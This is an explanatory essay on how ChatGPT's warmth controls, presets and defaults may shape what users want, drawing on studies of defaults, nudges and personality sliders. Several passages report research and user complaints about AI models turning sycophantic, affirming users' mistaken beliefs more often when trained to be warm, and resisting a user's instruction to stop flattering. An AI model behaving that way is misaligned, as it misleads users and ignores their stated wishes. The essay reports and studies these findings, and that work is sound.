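# How the menu of customization options shapes what users want from AI

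## Customization menus and three ways they can affect a user

A customization menu is the set of settings a person can use to adjust how an AI system behaves, including each setting's name, range and default. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has one that includes a setting called Warmth. People use these menus to tell an assistant what they want from it, but the menus may also affect what people want in more than one way.

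Suppose a user, Ruth, has a job interview coming up and finds ChatGPT's replies a little stiff. She opens Personalization from her profile menu and finds a Warmth setting with three options, More, Default and Less, with Default already selected. *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for these settings, illustrates them with replies to a request for interview tips. The sample for More begins "You've got this. A little prep goes a long way", and the sample for Less begins "Preparation should include company research, practiced responses to common questions". Both give much the same advice, and the page describes Less as a more emotionally neutral tone at the same length and completeness. Ruth doesn't see these samples in the menu, which shows only the names of the options.

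### The controls in December 2026

OpenAI groups four controls under the name Characteristics: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. A control is a single adjustable item on the menu, and each of these has the same three positions. Users also choose a preset, which is a named bundle of traits chosen as a whole, in a setting called "Base style and tone". In September 2026 OpenAI listed the presets as Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Seven presets and four controls with three positions each give 567 combinations, not counting any instructions Ruth types herself.

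A preset is only one influence on the replies Ruth gets, and sometimes a weak one. She can also write custom instructions about how ChatGPT should respond, and ChatGPT's memory keeps details from earlier conversations. These layers can conflict. According to OpenAI, a saved memory that Ruth likes serious, professional answers may weaken or override the Friendly preset. If she asks for an email or a résumé, the text follows her instructions and the context, and may not reflect the personality she picked at all.

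Some of the press called the new controls sliders, including ARY News in the headline of *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025), though the article lists the options as More, Less or Default. The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* had wanted sliders and complained of getting "three simple, if uninspiring, options". The difference matters for Ruth because she cannot choose slightly more warmth than Default. To get more warmth she has to choose More, and OpenAI decides how much that adds.

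OpenAI first tried a novelty personality for ChatGPT, an irreverent character called Monday, which was available for the month of April 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The first set of presets came with the GPT-5 model on 7 August 2025: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, alongside Default. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced that Listener was now Friendly, Robot was now Efficient, and Professional, Candid and Quirky had joined the list. It also described an experiment with finer controls over how concise, warm or scannable replies were and how often they used emojis. The controls that reached users on 19 December, called Characteristics, included one for enthusiasm but none for concision. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) speculated that they were a response to the outcry earlier that year, when GPT-5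 replaced the chattier GPT-4o.

The Default option kept its name while its behaviour changed. Eight days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI made the default personality warmer because users had found it too reserved. The November model was warmer still, and in January 2026 OpenAI made the default more conversational. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported another change in May, with more personalization and fewer gratuitous emojis. Someone who has kept Default since August 2025 has therefore used at least five versions of it, possibly without ever making a decision about tone.

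Anthropic's Claude relies more on the user's own words. *Understanding Claude's personalization features* names three tools: instructions for the whole account, instructions for a single project, and styles. Styles are the closest equivalent to ChatGPT's presets. *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* introduced them with options such as Formal and Concise, plus custom styles based on samples of the user's writing. Anthropic said users could hide most of the preset styles, but not Normal or Concise. It is unclear whether styles are still on the menu. By July 2026, Anthropic's help index, *Personalization and settings*, had no article devoted to them, though it had one on break reminders and quiet hours.

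Ruth would have to think of warmth herself when filling in Claude's instruction box. Anthropic's suggestions for what to write there include preferred methods, common terms and general communication instructions, which leaves her to decide what to ask for. ChatGPT's menu lists warmth by name and lets her choose more or less of it.

### Choice, preference and value

A choice is the act of picking an option on a particular occasion, or knowingly keeping one that is already set. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and can be brief or lifelong. A value is something a person treats as worth caring about and uses to judge options, including their own preferences.

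A user's choice, preference and values can all differ. Ruth, for example, has an interview in three days. She chooses to leave the Warmth menu on Default because she has no time to experiment this week. If someone showed her a warm reply and a standard one side by side, she would prefer the warm one, because encouragement is pleasant so close to an interview. But she values finding out which of her answers are weak while she can still fix them, and she suspects that she stops rehearsing when she feels encouraged. Judged by that value, she should be wary of her liking for the warm reply.

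Ruth may not need to pick Less to get the frankness she values. When OpenAI made GPT-5's default warmer in August 2025, it described warmth as small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and distinguished this from sycophancy, which it defined as excessive flattery that can feel insincere. It also said its internal tests found no increase in sycophancy after the change. If warmth and frankness do vary independently in the model, Ruth can have both, and her preference and her value were never in conflict. She can't tell from the menu whether they do. She might do better to leave Warmth alone and try the Candid preset, which is meant to give honest feedback.

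Fidji Simo drew a related distinction as OpenAI's head of applications in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, written when the November presets came out. Simo separates "what people say they want in the moment" from what they want from AI over time. Simo gives the example of someone who could edit a husband's traits and might be tempted to make him always agree, which would clearly be a bad idea.

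The example is a good one, but Simo treats two contrasts in it as one. The first is between a passing want and a lasting want, and the second is between wanting something and judging it good. A person could want an agreeable husband for thirty years and consider that want a weakness the whole time. Simo describes the company's aim as "optimizing for long-term value over short-term satisfaction", which could refer to either contrast. If long-term value means whatever users go on wanting, the aim addresses only the first contrast. If it means what users would judge to be good, OpenAI could not identify it just by watching what they keep wanting.

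### Three effects

The mildest effect a menu can have is to change which option is selected without changing what users want. Ruth might have left Warmth on Default because she never found the page, or because changing it took more taps than it seemed worth. The best-known effect of this kind is the tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. In an unusually pure case, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's Nerdy preset on 17 March 2026 and moved everyone who had selected it to the default personality. Those users' setting changed without any action on their part, and their opinion of Nerdy presumably stayed the same.

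A menu can also shape a preference at the moment of choosing. Many people have no existing view about how warm a chatbot should be. When Ruth sees Warmth with a More above it and a Less below, she may work out an answer on the spot from what the menu supplies, such as the word's friendly associations or the sense that Default is what the makers recommend. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, as opposed to one retrieved from a stored ranking. It is a real preference that she would defend if asked, but a different menu might have led her to a different one.

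TechRadar's reviewer may be an example of this. He turned up warmth and enthusiasm, combined them with the Cynical preset to hear how the result would sound, and reported, "I kind of like this ChatGPT." He thought he might keep it for a while. It seems unlikely that he wanted a warm, enthusiastic cynic beforehand. But he may always have enjoyed dry humour with some affection behind it, in which case the menu helped him find a taste he already had. One reviewer's weekend isn't enough evidence to tell whether the menu created the taste or revealed it.

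The third effect comes later. Ruth selects More, gets the job, and keeps using ChatGPT for a year. By then neutral replies feel curt to her, even from other assistants, and she would choose warmth from any menu. Living with the setting has changed her continuing wants. This effect could explain the complaints about GPT-5's coolness, since GPT-4o's users had had time to get used to its manner. But the complaints would fit equally well if the people who stuck with GPT-4o already liked chatty assistants.

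One of these effects can lead to another. If OpenAI had shipped the control with More preselected, Ruth might have left it there out of inertia, and a year of warm replies might then have changed her taste. The first effect would have led to the third without her ever deliberately forming a view.

### What would tell them apart

An experiment could separate the three effects, at least in outline. Every new user would see a Warmth screen at signup, set initially to Default for a random half and to More for the other half. Suppose 20 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second finish with More selected (the figures are invented). The starting position has clearly changed what people selected. To find out whether it changed anything else, the researcher needs to measure preference without the menu, by showing people two unlabelled replies to the same question, one warm and one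 neutral, and asking which they would rather have.

The researcher runs this blind comparison on the day of sign-up, before anyone has gotten used to a setting, and again six months later. By then, both groups have spent a few weeks on identical settings, so nobody is merely reacting to a recent change.

| Do the groups differ on the day? | Do they differ six months later? | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
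| No | No | The menu changed selections only |
| Yes | No | The menu shaped a preference at the moment of choosing, and it faded |
| No | Yes | Living with the setting changed what people go on wanting |
| Yes | Yes | A preference formed at the screen has lasted, or use of the setting has renewed it |

OpenAI's record of the settings selected at sign-up would be the same in all four rows, with 20 per cent of one group on More and 60 per cent of the other. Random assignment matters here because, if the researcher compared people who had chosen More with people who had not, a difference after six months might show only that warmth appeals to the people who pick it.

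The second row needs more evidence, because a menu might also overturn a ranking that people already had. One check is to give some users the same blind comparison twice, a few days apart, before they see the Warmth screen. If their answers are inconsistent, they had at most a weak ranking to overturn.

The design still has weak points. A blind comparison is itself a menu with two options, and people may first form a view while answering it, so the researcher would want different people in the two rounds. The model would also have to stay fixed for six months, and OpenAI usually changes its default tone sooner than that, judging by its record since August 2025. How long to keep people on identical settings is a judgement call, because a taste that lasts through three weeks of neutral replies may not last through a year.

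Learning is a harder problem because it can look like a change of taste. Six months with More might teach Ruth that warm replies calm her down and that she prepares better when calm. She would then rank More above Default, and keep doing so, although her underlying goal is still to prepare well. The table would group her with the people whose tastes had shifted. To distinguish learning from a change of taste, the researcher could let everyone in both groups try each setting for two weeks before the last comparison. If the gap between the groups then closes, a difference in information probably explains most of it, but if the gap remains, a change of taste is the better explanation.

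Most of the experiments relevant to these effects involved consumer goods or policies, not chatbots. Applying their results to Ruth's menu assumes that people choose how an assistant talks to them in roughly the way they choose a product or a plan. That may be true for the first effect, since not bothering to change a setting is much the same whatever the setting controls. It is less clear for the third, because few products talk to their owner every day in a style the owner chose.

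## Which behaviours get a control

Before Ruth can pick a level of warmth, someone at OpenAI has to decide to make warmth a setting. An assistant can vary in far more ways than a menu can list, such as how often it disagrees, how it signals doubt, whether it names its sources, how much knowledge it assumes, and whether it asks a question before answering. A designer adds controls for a few of these behaviours, and the company sets the rest for everyone.

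ChatGPT's four Characteristics all concern how a reply sounds or looks. Ruth most wants to learn which of her interview answers are weak, and none of the four covers that. The Candid preset comes nearest, but choosing it means accepting whatever else OpenAI has bundled with it. Otherwise she can describe what she wants in her custom instructions, complain, or switch to another assistant. To describe it, she has to notice the want and put it into words. A complaint will probably work only if many other users make it too, as they did about GPT-5's coolness. If she switches, OpenAI can see that she left but won't know the reason.

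Asking users first doesn't prevent this narrowing. For *From Prompting to Partnering*, Thu and Kocaballi (2025) interviewed eight everyday users of ChatGPT, who wanted it to remember their preferences between sessions, keep a profile of them and tailor its answers to what they already knew. The customization panel in the resulting prototype had three settings: length, tone and temperature (how random the model's word choices are). Perhaps these were easier to build and to fit on a panel than a memory of the user.

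### What people ask for in their own words

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when an earlier survey, PRISM, asked them to instruct an AI how to behave. The answers average about 40 words and predate the current menus, but the respondents had no list of settings to pick from. Truthfulness was the most common quality, mentioned in 49 per cent of answers, followed by friendliness and care (23 per cent) and politeness (22 per cent). The question asked for "characteristics, personality traits or features", wording that was, if anything, more likely to produce answers about manner.

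A designer could fairly answer that nobody would set Truthfulness to Less. A control is useful where people disagree and either direction is safe, and a quality everybody wants should be built in for everybody. Human likeness meets the first condition, since of the 15 per cent of respondents who mentioned it, 57 per cent asked for it and 33 per cent rejected it. Warmth, which overlaps with human likeness, is reasonable to make adjustable.

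But that answer doesn't settle the question for truthfulness, because the people who asked for it meant different things. Some wanted sources for claims, some wanted expert consensus, others wanted every side laid out so they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought political correctness kept out. A menu could offer several of these, for instance with a switch for citing sources or marking uncertain statements.

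People who have already customized an AI show a similar gap. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) asked 169 of them in the UK and the US open questions for *I wanted it to feel more personal* between November 2025 and April 2026. Of these participants, 63 per cent had customized an OpenAI product. The researchers sorted the answers into seven motives, and most participants had several.

| Motive for customizing | Share of the 169 | Nearest item on ChatGPT's menu |
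|---|---|---|
| More useful, efficient help | 83% | Headers and lists; Efficient preset |
| Emotional support or companionship | 40% | Warmth; Friendly preset |
| Trust and reliability | 24% | None |
| More pushback | 19% | No control; Candid preset |
| A chosen degree of human likeness | 14% | Warmth, enthusiasm and emojis, in part |
| Creativity or playfulness | 14% | Enthusiasm; Quirky preset |
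| An extension of the self | 10% | None |

The shares depend on how the researchers interpreted free-text answers, and the matches in the last column are loose. Even so, the menu covers companionship better than reliability or pushback. The participants who wanted pushback wanted an assistant that would disagree, find the weak points in an argument and hold them to their goals. One of them complained that recent models were "awfully sycophantic" and that the AI was "quite resistant to my instructions" to stop, so even an explicit request didn't get this person what they wanted.

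Users who wanted reliability also wrote instructions, such as telling the AI to check its answers against credible sources. Skjuve and colleagues did not test whether these instructions made the answers more accurate. They suspect that the instructions may raise trust without raising accuracy. They consider this part of what they call pseudo-autonomy, a sense of control over a system whose maker still decides most of what it does.

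These are also the motives of unusually committed users. Skjuve and colleagues asked 1,071 people who had reported some experience with this kind of AI whether they had personalized an AI companion "in a more permanent way", for example with custom instructions or by creating their own character. Only about one in five gave a clear yes, and the study excluded the other 858.

That result doesn't show how many people use customization menus. The 858 include people who answered "Not sure" or "Maybe". The words "AI companion" may have put off someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets and has set it to Efficient. Some of the yeses were also wrong, and the researchers later dropped 16 people who seemed to have misunderstood what customization meant. The question also doesn't show why someone said no. They might have been content with the default, might never have found the settings, or might have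 looked through them and seen nothing they wanted.

### Eight sliders and sixty people

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave people a control for disagreement. Their chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had eight five-point sliders: Decency, Profoundness, Instability, Vibrancy, Engagement, Neuroticism, Serviceability and Subservience. Serviceability meant helpfulness. Subservience ranged from 1, an assistant that may challenge the user, to 5, one that always agrees.

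Sixty people used the chatbot for three tasks in random order. They discussed a stressful week of deadlines in the informational task, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich in the emotional task, and how to lead a difficult team in the appraisal task. Each conversation lasted six exchanges. Participants set all eight sliders before it began and could move one after each exchange.

The researchers used a statistical method, latent profile analysis, to group people with similar settings. They had ChatGPT suggest a name for each group and checked the names themselves.

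| Task | Commonest profile at the start | Commonest profile at the end | Share of the starting group that moved into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Balanced Engaging Guide (51.7%) | High-Functioning Supportive Partner (46.7%) | 71% |
| Emotional | Supportive Engager (81%) | Highly Capable Supportive Partner (58.3%) | 69.4% |
| Appraisal | Stable Service-Oriented Assistant (43.3%) | Stable Reliable Helper (58.3%) | 84.6% |

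People agreed most about the emotional task, where everyone fell into one of two profiles at both stages. They agreed least about the appraisal task, which began with six profiles and ended with five. The informational task went from four profiles to three, and a second large group, the Calm Reliable Assistant, made up 38.3 per cent at the end. The leading final profiles in all three tasks included high Serviceability.

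Jayasiriwardene and colleagues read the shifts as a move towards closer, more partner-like roles. The names may exaggerate this move. The Supportive Engager and the Highly Capable Supportive Partner are both high on the same four traits (Decency, Engagement, Profoundness and Serviceability), so some of the movement between them could be a matter of degree. The paper is also inconsistent about how people made these shifts. In the results, the researchers class 63.3 per cent of participants in the informational task as explorers who kept adjusting, but in the discussion they describe most of them as settling early.

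Across the tasks, people changed Engagement and Decency least and Neuroticism, Subservience and Instability most. The authors suggest guaranteeing the stable traits by default and leaving the others adjustable. People used a control for disagreement when they had one, but that may not mean they want one. They also kept moving Neuroticism and Instability, which they rated among the least relevant traits, and someone who keeps lowering Neuroticism may only want a chatbot that isn't anxious. The authors acknowledge that some people may have moved sliders out of curiosity.

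The bigger limit is that all sixty people saw the same eight sliders, so the study can't isolate the effect of the menu. The traits came from earlier research on the personality GPT-3 displayed in conversation, not from what users had asked for. Serviceability did well compared with the seven other traits, but accuracy wasn't one of them. To measure the menu's effect, a researcher could give a random half of the participants a panel without the Subservience slider. If those people still asked for disagreement in words, the want would not depend on having the slider. If they never brought it up and were just as satisfied, the slider may have prompted the want.

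The missing comparison also affects the finding on trust. Participants rated their trust in AI generally at 3.57 out of 5 before the study and their trust in this chatbot at 3.85 afterwards. Because no group used the chatbot without sliders, the rise could come from the sliders, a pleasant conversation, or the switch from asking about AI generally to asking about this chatbot.

One behaviour without a slider did attract a complaint. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to hold back its complete answer until the last of the six exchanges, and nothing on the panel could make it answer sooner. A participant found it "annoying how long it took to get the answer".

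### More sliders and conflicting values

A designer might respond by adding a control for everything people care about. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, came close to trying this, though with social media feeds and not with assistants. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists 19, including caring, tradition and achievement. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each value. Each value also had a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's place in the feed depended on the sum

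score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉,

where each w is a weight and each v is the post's score on that value.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed from X, formerly Twitter, side by side. One used X's ranking and the other ranked posts by a single value that the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50. They recognized a feed that favoured caring 89.7 per cent of the time, but one that favoured freedom to determine one's own actions only 62 per cent of the time. The difficulty of spotting some values may be one reason menus tend to offer controls over manner, such as emoji use, where users can see a change at a glance.

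The second experiment let 250 people move the sliders. Everyone saw all 19, but depending on their group they could move at most one, two, three, four, five or all of them. People who moved exactly one slider recognized their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who moved more than one. Almost all of the drop came between one slider and several. After that recognition levelled off, and the downward trend per extra slider was not statistically significant.

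Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think the cause is probably the mental effort of keeping several active values in mind while judging a feed. They didn't test this directly, and people who could move more sliders did not report significantly more effort in setting them. Another possible cause is the scoring formula. Suppose Ruth sets both Caring and Achievement to 1. A post that scores 6 for caring and 0 for achievement gets a total of 6, as does a post with the reverse scores or one with 3 for each. The top of her feed then mixes such posts so that neither value stands out, and she could fail to see a pattern however hard she concentrated.

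Caring and achievement also conflict in Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, with those that share a motivation next to each other and those that conflict on opposite sides. The panel let people adjust each value separately, so Ruth could turn up both without any sign that they tend to conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their design masked some conflicts in this way. The 47 people who could move every slider did tend to favour neighbouring values together more than opposing ones, but the correlation was weak, at −0.15.

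ChatGPT's menu has the same structure on a smaller scale. Ruth can combine the Candid preset with More warmth without any warning that the two might conflict.

### Dividing one behaviour into several controls

Designers also decide how many controls to split a behaviour into, and this can affect how much weight people give it. In 2005 the psychologists Craig Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb described partition dependence, the finding that dividing one category into several raises the total share people give it. Their evidence came from decisions about money and consumer choices, not AI settings. A common explanation is that people start near an even split across the categories they see, then adjust too little towards their own view.

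Suppose OpenAI asked Ruth to divide 100 points between the improvements she would like, and that on reflection she would give 30 to style and 70 to frankness. (The figures are invented.) Suppose also that she starts from an even split and moves only halfway to her considered view. If the form lists just style and frankness, she starts at 50 each and ends with 40 for style and 60 for frankness. If the form replaces style with warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis, each of the five items starts at 20. Style then starts at 80 in total and ends at 55, which leaves 45 for frankness. Ruth's opinion is the same in both cases, but she appears to care more about style on the second form.

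A customization menu isn't quite like this, because turning up warmth doesn't use up points that Ruth could have spent elsewhere. The effect should carry over only where something is scarce, most likely her patience. If she makes two changes and closes the page, both will probably concern style if the menu has four controls for style and none for frankness. The second feed experiment came closer to a real budget, since most participants could move only a few sliders. Six of the 19 sliders were under the heading "Stability" and four were under "Personal Growth". Everyone saw the same division, so the experiment can't show whether the extra sliders led to extra moves.

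A finer division can affect the feed even if people's choices are unbiased. The scores add up, so if Ruth turns up both Caring and Equality, a post about looking after strangers may count under both.

### What the word "warmth" leaves out

Ruth can tell from a control's name which behaviour it is meant to change, but not what else will change with it. The main worry about warmth is that it may reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the AI's replies in 1,617 conversations to be warmer with the same content, then further trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on those conversations. They then asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

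The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Nearly all of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Further training did not always do damage, since two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style performed about as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

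Training of this kind alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies. A tone setting can instead add an instruction to the text the model reads before answering, leaving the weights unchanged. The sliders in Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' study worked this way. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried warm instructions on two models, errors still rose, but by less and not as consistently as after training. If ChatGPT's Warmth control works by instruction, this result is the closer comparison, and the 7.43-point figure probably overstates the risk to Ruth.

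Sometimes, however, an instruction works better than training. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tried to bring out 15 traits, such as honesty, humour and curiosity, in eight versions of open models. In models already trained to follow instructions, telling the model to express a trait worked far better than training it to. In one, the trait appeared in 53.8 per cent of replies after an instruction and 3.9 per cent after training.

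Arora and colleagues also found that raising one trait can raise others. When they combined training with instructions, raising creativity also raised innovation, and raising justice also raised fairness. All 15 traits, even privacy and humour, made the models more validating towards the user. A control labelled Humour might therefore also make an assistant more likely to tell Ruth she is right. Scores on question-answering tests barely changed overall. On the test of common misconceptions, where Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did 8.4 points worse, some of Arora and colleagues' models improved and others declined.

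The link between warmth and error looks less uniform in newer work. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 small open models. Agreeable personas made some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, considerably more sycophantic, but in others the effect was absent or reversed. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) tested instructions and two kinds of training, and found that the effects of warmth varied with task, model and method. After one kind of training, much of the damage came from the conversations used as training material, not from rewriting them to sound warm. That weakens the case against warmth itself, although training aimed at empathy still made models worse at recalling facts.

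So controls with the same label could have different side effects on two assistants, or on one assistant before and after an update. OpenAI's August 2025 tests for sycophancy predate the Warmth control and don't show how its More setting affects a later model. Anyone with an account could check by asking ChatGPT the same questions under Less, Default and More, including a mistaken belief in each question, and counting how often it corrects the mistakes under each setting.

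## The setting already selected

Someone also has to decide where each control starts. ChatGPT's Warmth control starts on an option called Default, and Ruth has never changed it. In the general sense, a default is whatever applies if the user does nothing, so OpenAI could have made More or Less the default. Researchers have studied defaults for decades, mostly in areas unrelated to AI, such as pensions and organ donation. There is much less evidence from AI systems, and some of it concerns AI agents that choose on a person's behalf.

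### Why people leave a default alone

The best-known example is organ donation. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* recounts Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's finding that donation rates were higher where people were donors unless they opted out than where they had to sign up. *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* lists Johnson and Goldstein's three explanations as effort, loss aversion and implied endorsement. Any of them could explain Ruth's setting, but they lead to different predictions.

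Effort includes the mental work of deciding as well as physical work, such as finding a mailbox. Ruth can change Warmth with a few taps, but to learn whether she likes More, she would have to try it on several questions and compare the replies. If effort keeps her on Default, she would have stayed on More just as readily if the control had started there. OpenAI could then reduce the effect of the starting setting by making the choice easier, for example with a one-tap question under a reply. Users who care a lot about tone would probably change the setting wherever it starts.

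People may also read a default as advice. According to *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, consumers make assumptions about why a firm set a default and may conclude that the firm endorses it. Ruth has some reason to do so, since OpenAI has seen far more people use warm and neutral replies than she has. If this is why she keeps the default, her opinion of OpenAI matters much more than the number of taps needed to change the setting. Fewer people would probably keep the default if OpenAI announced that it had chosen it at random. A user who suspected OpenAI of picking whatever tone keeps people chatting might even move away from it.

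Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. *Nudging to donate organs* gives the example of Bob, who attaches more value to keeping his organs after death when the rules assume he will keep them. The default has become his reference point, and he counts any departure from it as a loss. Ruth's case can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose More would give her 3 points' worth of extra encouragement and take away 2 points' worth of directness. Weighed evenly, More is better by 1. Now count every loss twice:

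value of switching = gains − 2 × losses

Switching from Default to More is worth 3 − (2 × 2) = −1, so she stays. If the control had started on More, switching to Default would be worth 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, so with the same tastes she would stay there too. This only happens if she feels that the current tone is already hers, so the effect should be weak on the day she signs up and grow as she gets used to the replies.

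All three explanations fit Ruth's behaviour so far, so her setting alone can't show which is right. Her reaction to an update that made Default's tone cooler would be better evidence. If she kept Default because she took it as advice, she should be content for OpenAI to revise that advice. If she kept it to save effort, she may put up with the new tone for the same reason. But if she has come to treat the old tone as her own, the change will feel like a loss and she may well complain.

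### How large the effect is

In 2019 Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson combined 58 studies of defaults, covering 73,675 participants in total, and estimated an average effect of d = 0.68 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At d = 0.68, the average person in one group scores higher than about 75 per cent of the other group.

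That description suits test scores better than settings, which a person either selects or doesn't. A standard conversion multiplies d by 1.81 to get the change in the logarithm of the odds. With a d of 0.68, preselecting an option multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 3.4. If 20 per cent of users would end up on More when it isn't preselected, about 46 per cent would do so when it is, with a confidence interval of roughly 40 to 53 per cent. In the invented sign-up experiment, where preselection raised the share on More from 20 to 60 per cent, d would be about 1, which is a stronger default effect than average.

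The 58 results varied widely. Most were positive, several showed no significant effect, and two were negative. Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions than on environmental ones. They also had larger effects when people took them as advice or as the existing state of affairs, which correspond to the second and third explanations for Ruth's behaviour. Differences in effort did not help explain the variation. These comparisons are only weak evidence because the studies differed in many ways at once, but they suggest an above-average effect for Warmth, a consumer setting whose starting option is named Default.

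### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or changing incentives much. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect size of d = 0.43. Two groups soon reanalysed the data and argued that the true average was probably far smaller.

Both groups were concerned about publication bias. Suppose twenty teams each run a small study of a nudge that does nothing. One of them will probably find an effect by luck, and if journals publish only that study, anyone who averages the published results will find an effect too.

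Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) by averaging several statistical models. Some of the models estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published. Others test whether imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, as they would if studies without significant results had gone unpublished. The figures below are values of d, with 95 per cent credible intervals.

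| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, using only each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Changing the structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Helping people follow through, such as with reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

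The paper's title fits the last two rows, where the evidence is clearly against an average effect. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the evidence is inconclusive, though it favored an effect by about three to one when Maier and colleagues used only the most precise results. They gave no separate figure for defaults.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They named defaults as an exception to the conclusion in their title, but this isn't independent support because they cited the 2019 analysis of 58 studies for it. Goldstein, who worked on the organ-donation research, also co-wrote the 2022 paper. In comments published in *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, Goldstein called the 0.43 average implausibly large but described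 default effects as "some of the biggest you will find".

Other critics rejected averaging itself. In Data Colada's *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons looked at the smallest and largest effects on food choice in the collection. In the smallest, people ordered slightly fewer vegetarian dishes when a restaurant menu listed them in a separate section (d = −0.24). In the largest, customers served 50% more pasta ate more of it (d = 3.08). The average of these two effects describes neither, and Barbara Rolls, an author of the pasta study, told Simonsohn and his colleagues that it had not involved a nudge.

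For nudges about money, Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate was zero, with no sign that effects varied between studies. Read literally, this means that automatically enrolling people in one kind of car insurance has no influence on which kind they end up with, which Data Colada found implausible. Data Colada also suggested that researchers may neglect defaults because everyone expects them to work. If so, the collection of studies could underrepresent large effects as well as failures.

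A 2026 reassessment, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, traced the near-zero averages to the correction models' assumption that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about as many nudges must backfire as succeed. Yet 91 per cent of the estimates in the collection are positive, so the models imply that many backfires went unpublished. The same data would arise if few nudges backfire, most do almost nothing and a minority have large effects, and the published results can't show which explanation is true.

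After correction for selection, the positive results in the reassessment averaged 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. Those that were also statistically significant averaged 0.60. These averages exclude the failures by design, so they are a poor guide to how a new nudge will perform, but they do make it hard to believe that the successes were all flukes.

Larger syntheses have the same difficulty. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports on a combination of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies, in which the average nudge had an effect of 0.27 before correction for publication bias. One correction method put the effect at 0.29, and another, which allows for small studies reporting larger effects, cut it to almost exactly zero. The category that contains defaults had the largest estimate, 0.40, but it didn't differ reliably from the other categories. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*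 (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled a wider range of interventions, including incentives and training, and the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* also notes that trials by two government nudge units shifted behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for trials published in academic journals. The gap is a good reason to be wary of published nudge results in general, but it doesn't show how well defaults work, because the researchers who made the comparison left out trials that changed a default.

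The direction of the effect of defaults seems fairly certain, but its size is much less so. The psychologist David Yeager, who also commented in *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, gave a reason to expect defaults to differ from other nudges. A default usually affects a single decision that stays in force, and experiments of that type tend to find an effect size (d) of about 1. A note on an energy bill has to influence what people do every evening, and even optimistic studies of such notes find a d of about 0.02.

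Warmth is a single decision that stays in force, so a default there probably has one of the stronger effects. Even if publication bias has doubled the estimate of 0.68, the remaining 0.34 would still raise the share of users on More from 20 to about 32 per cent. That share measures only what users have selected. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that people follow nudges more readily towards options they already wanted. In that case, the users who stay on a preselected More would disproportionately be those who like warmth anyway.

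### Reasoning by default in ChatGPT

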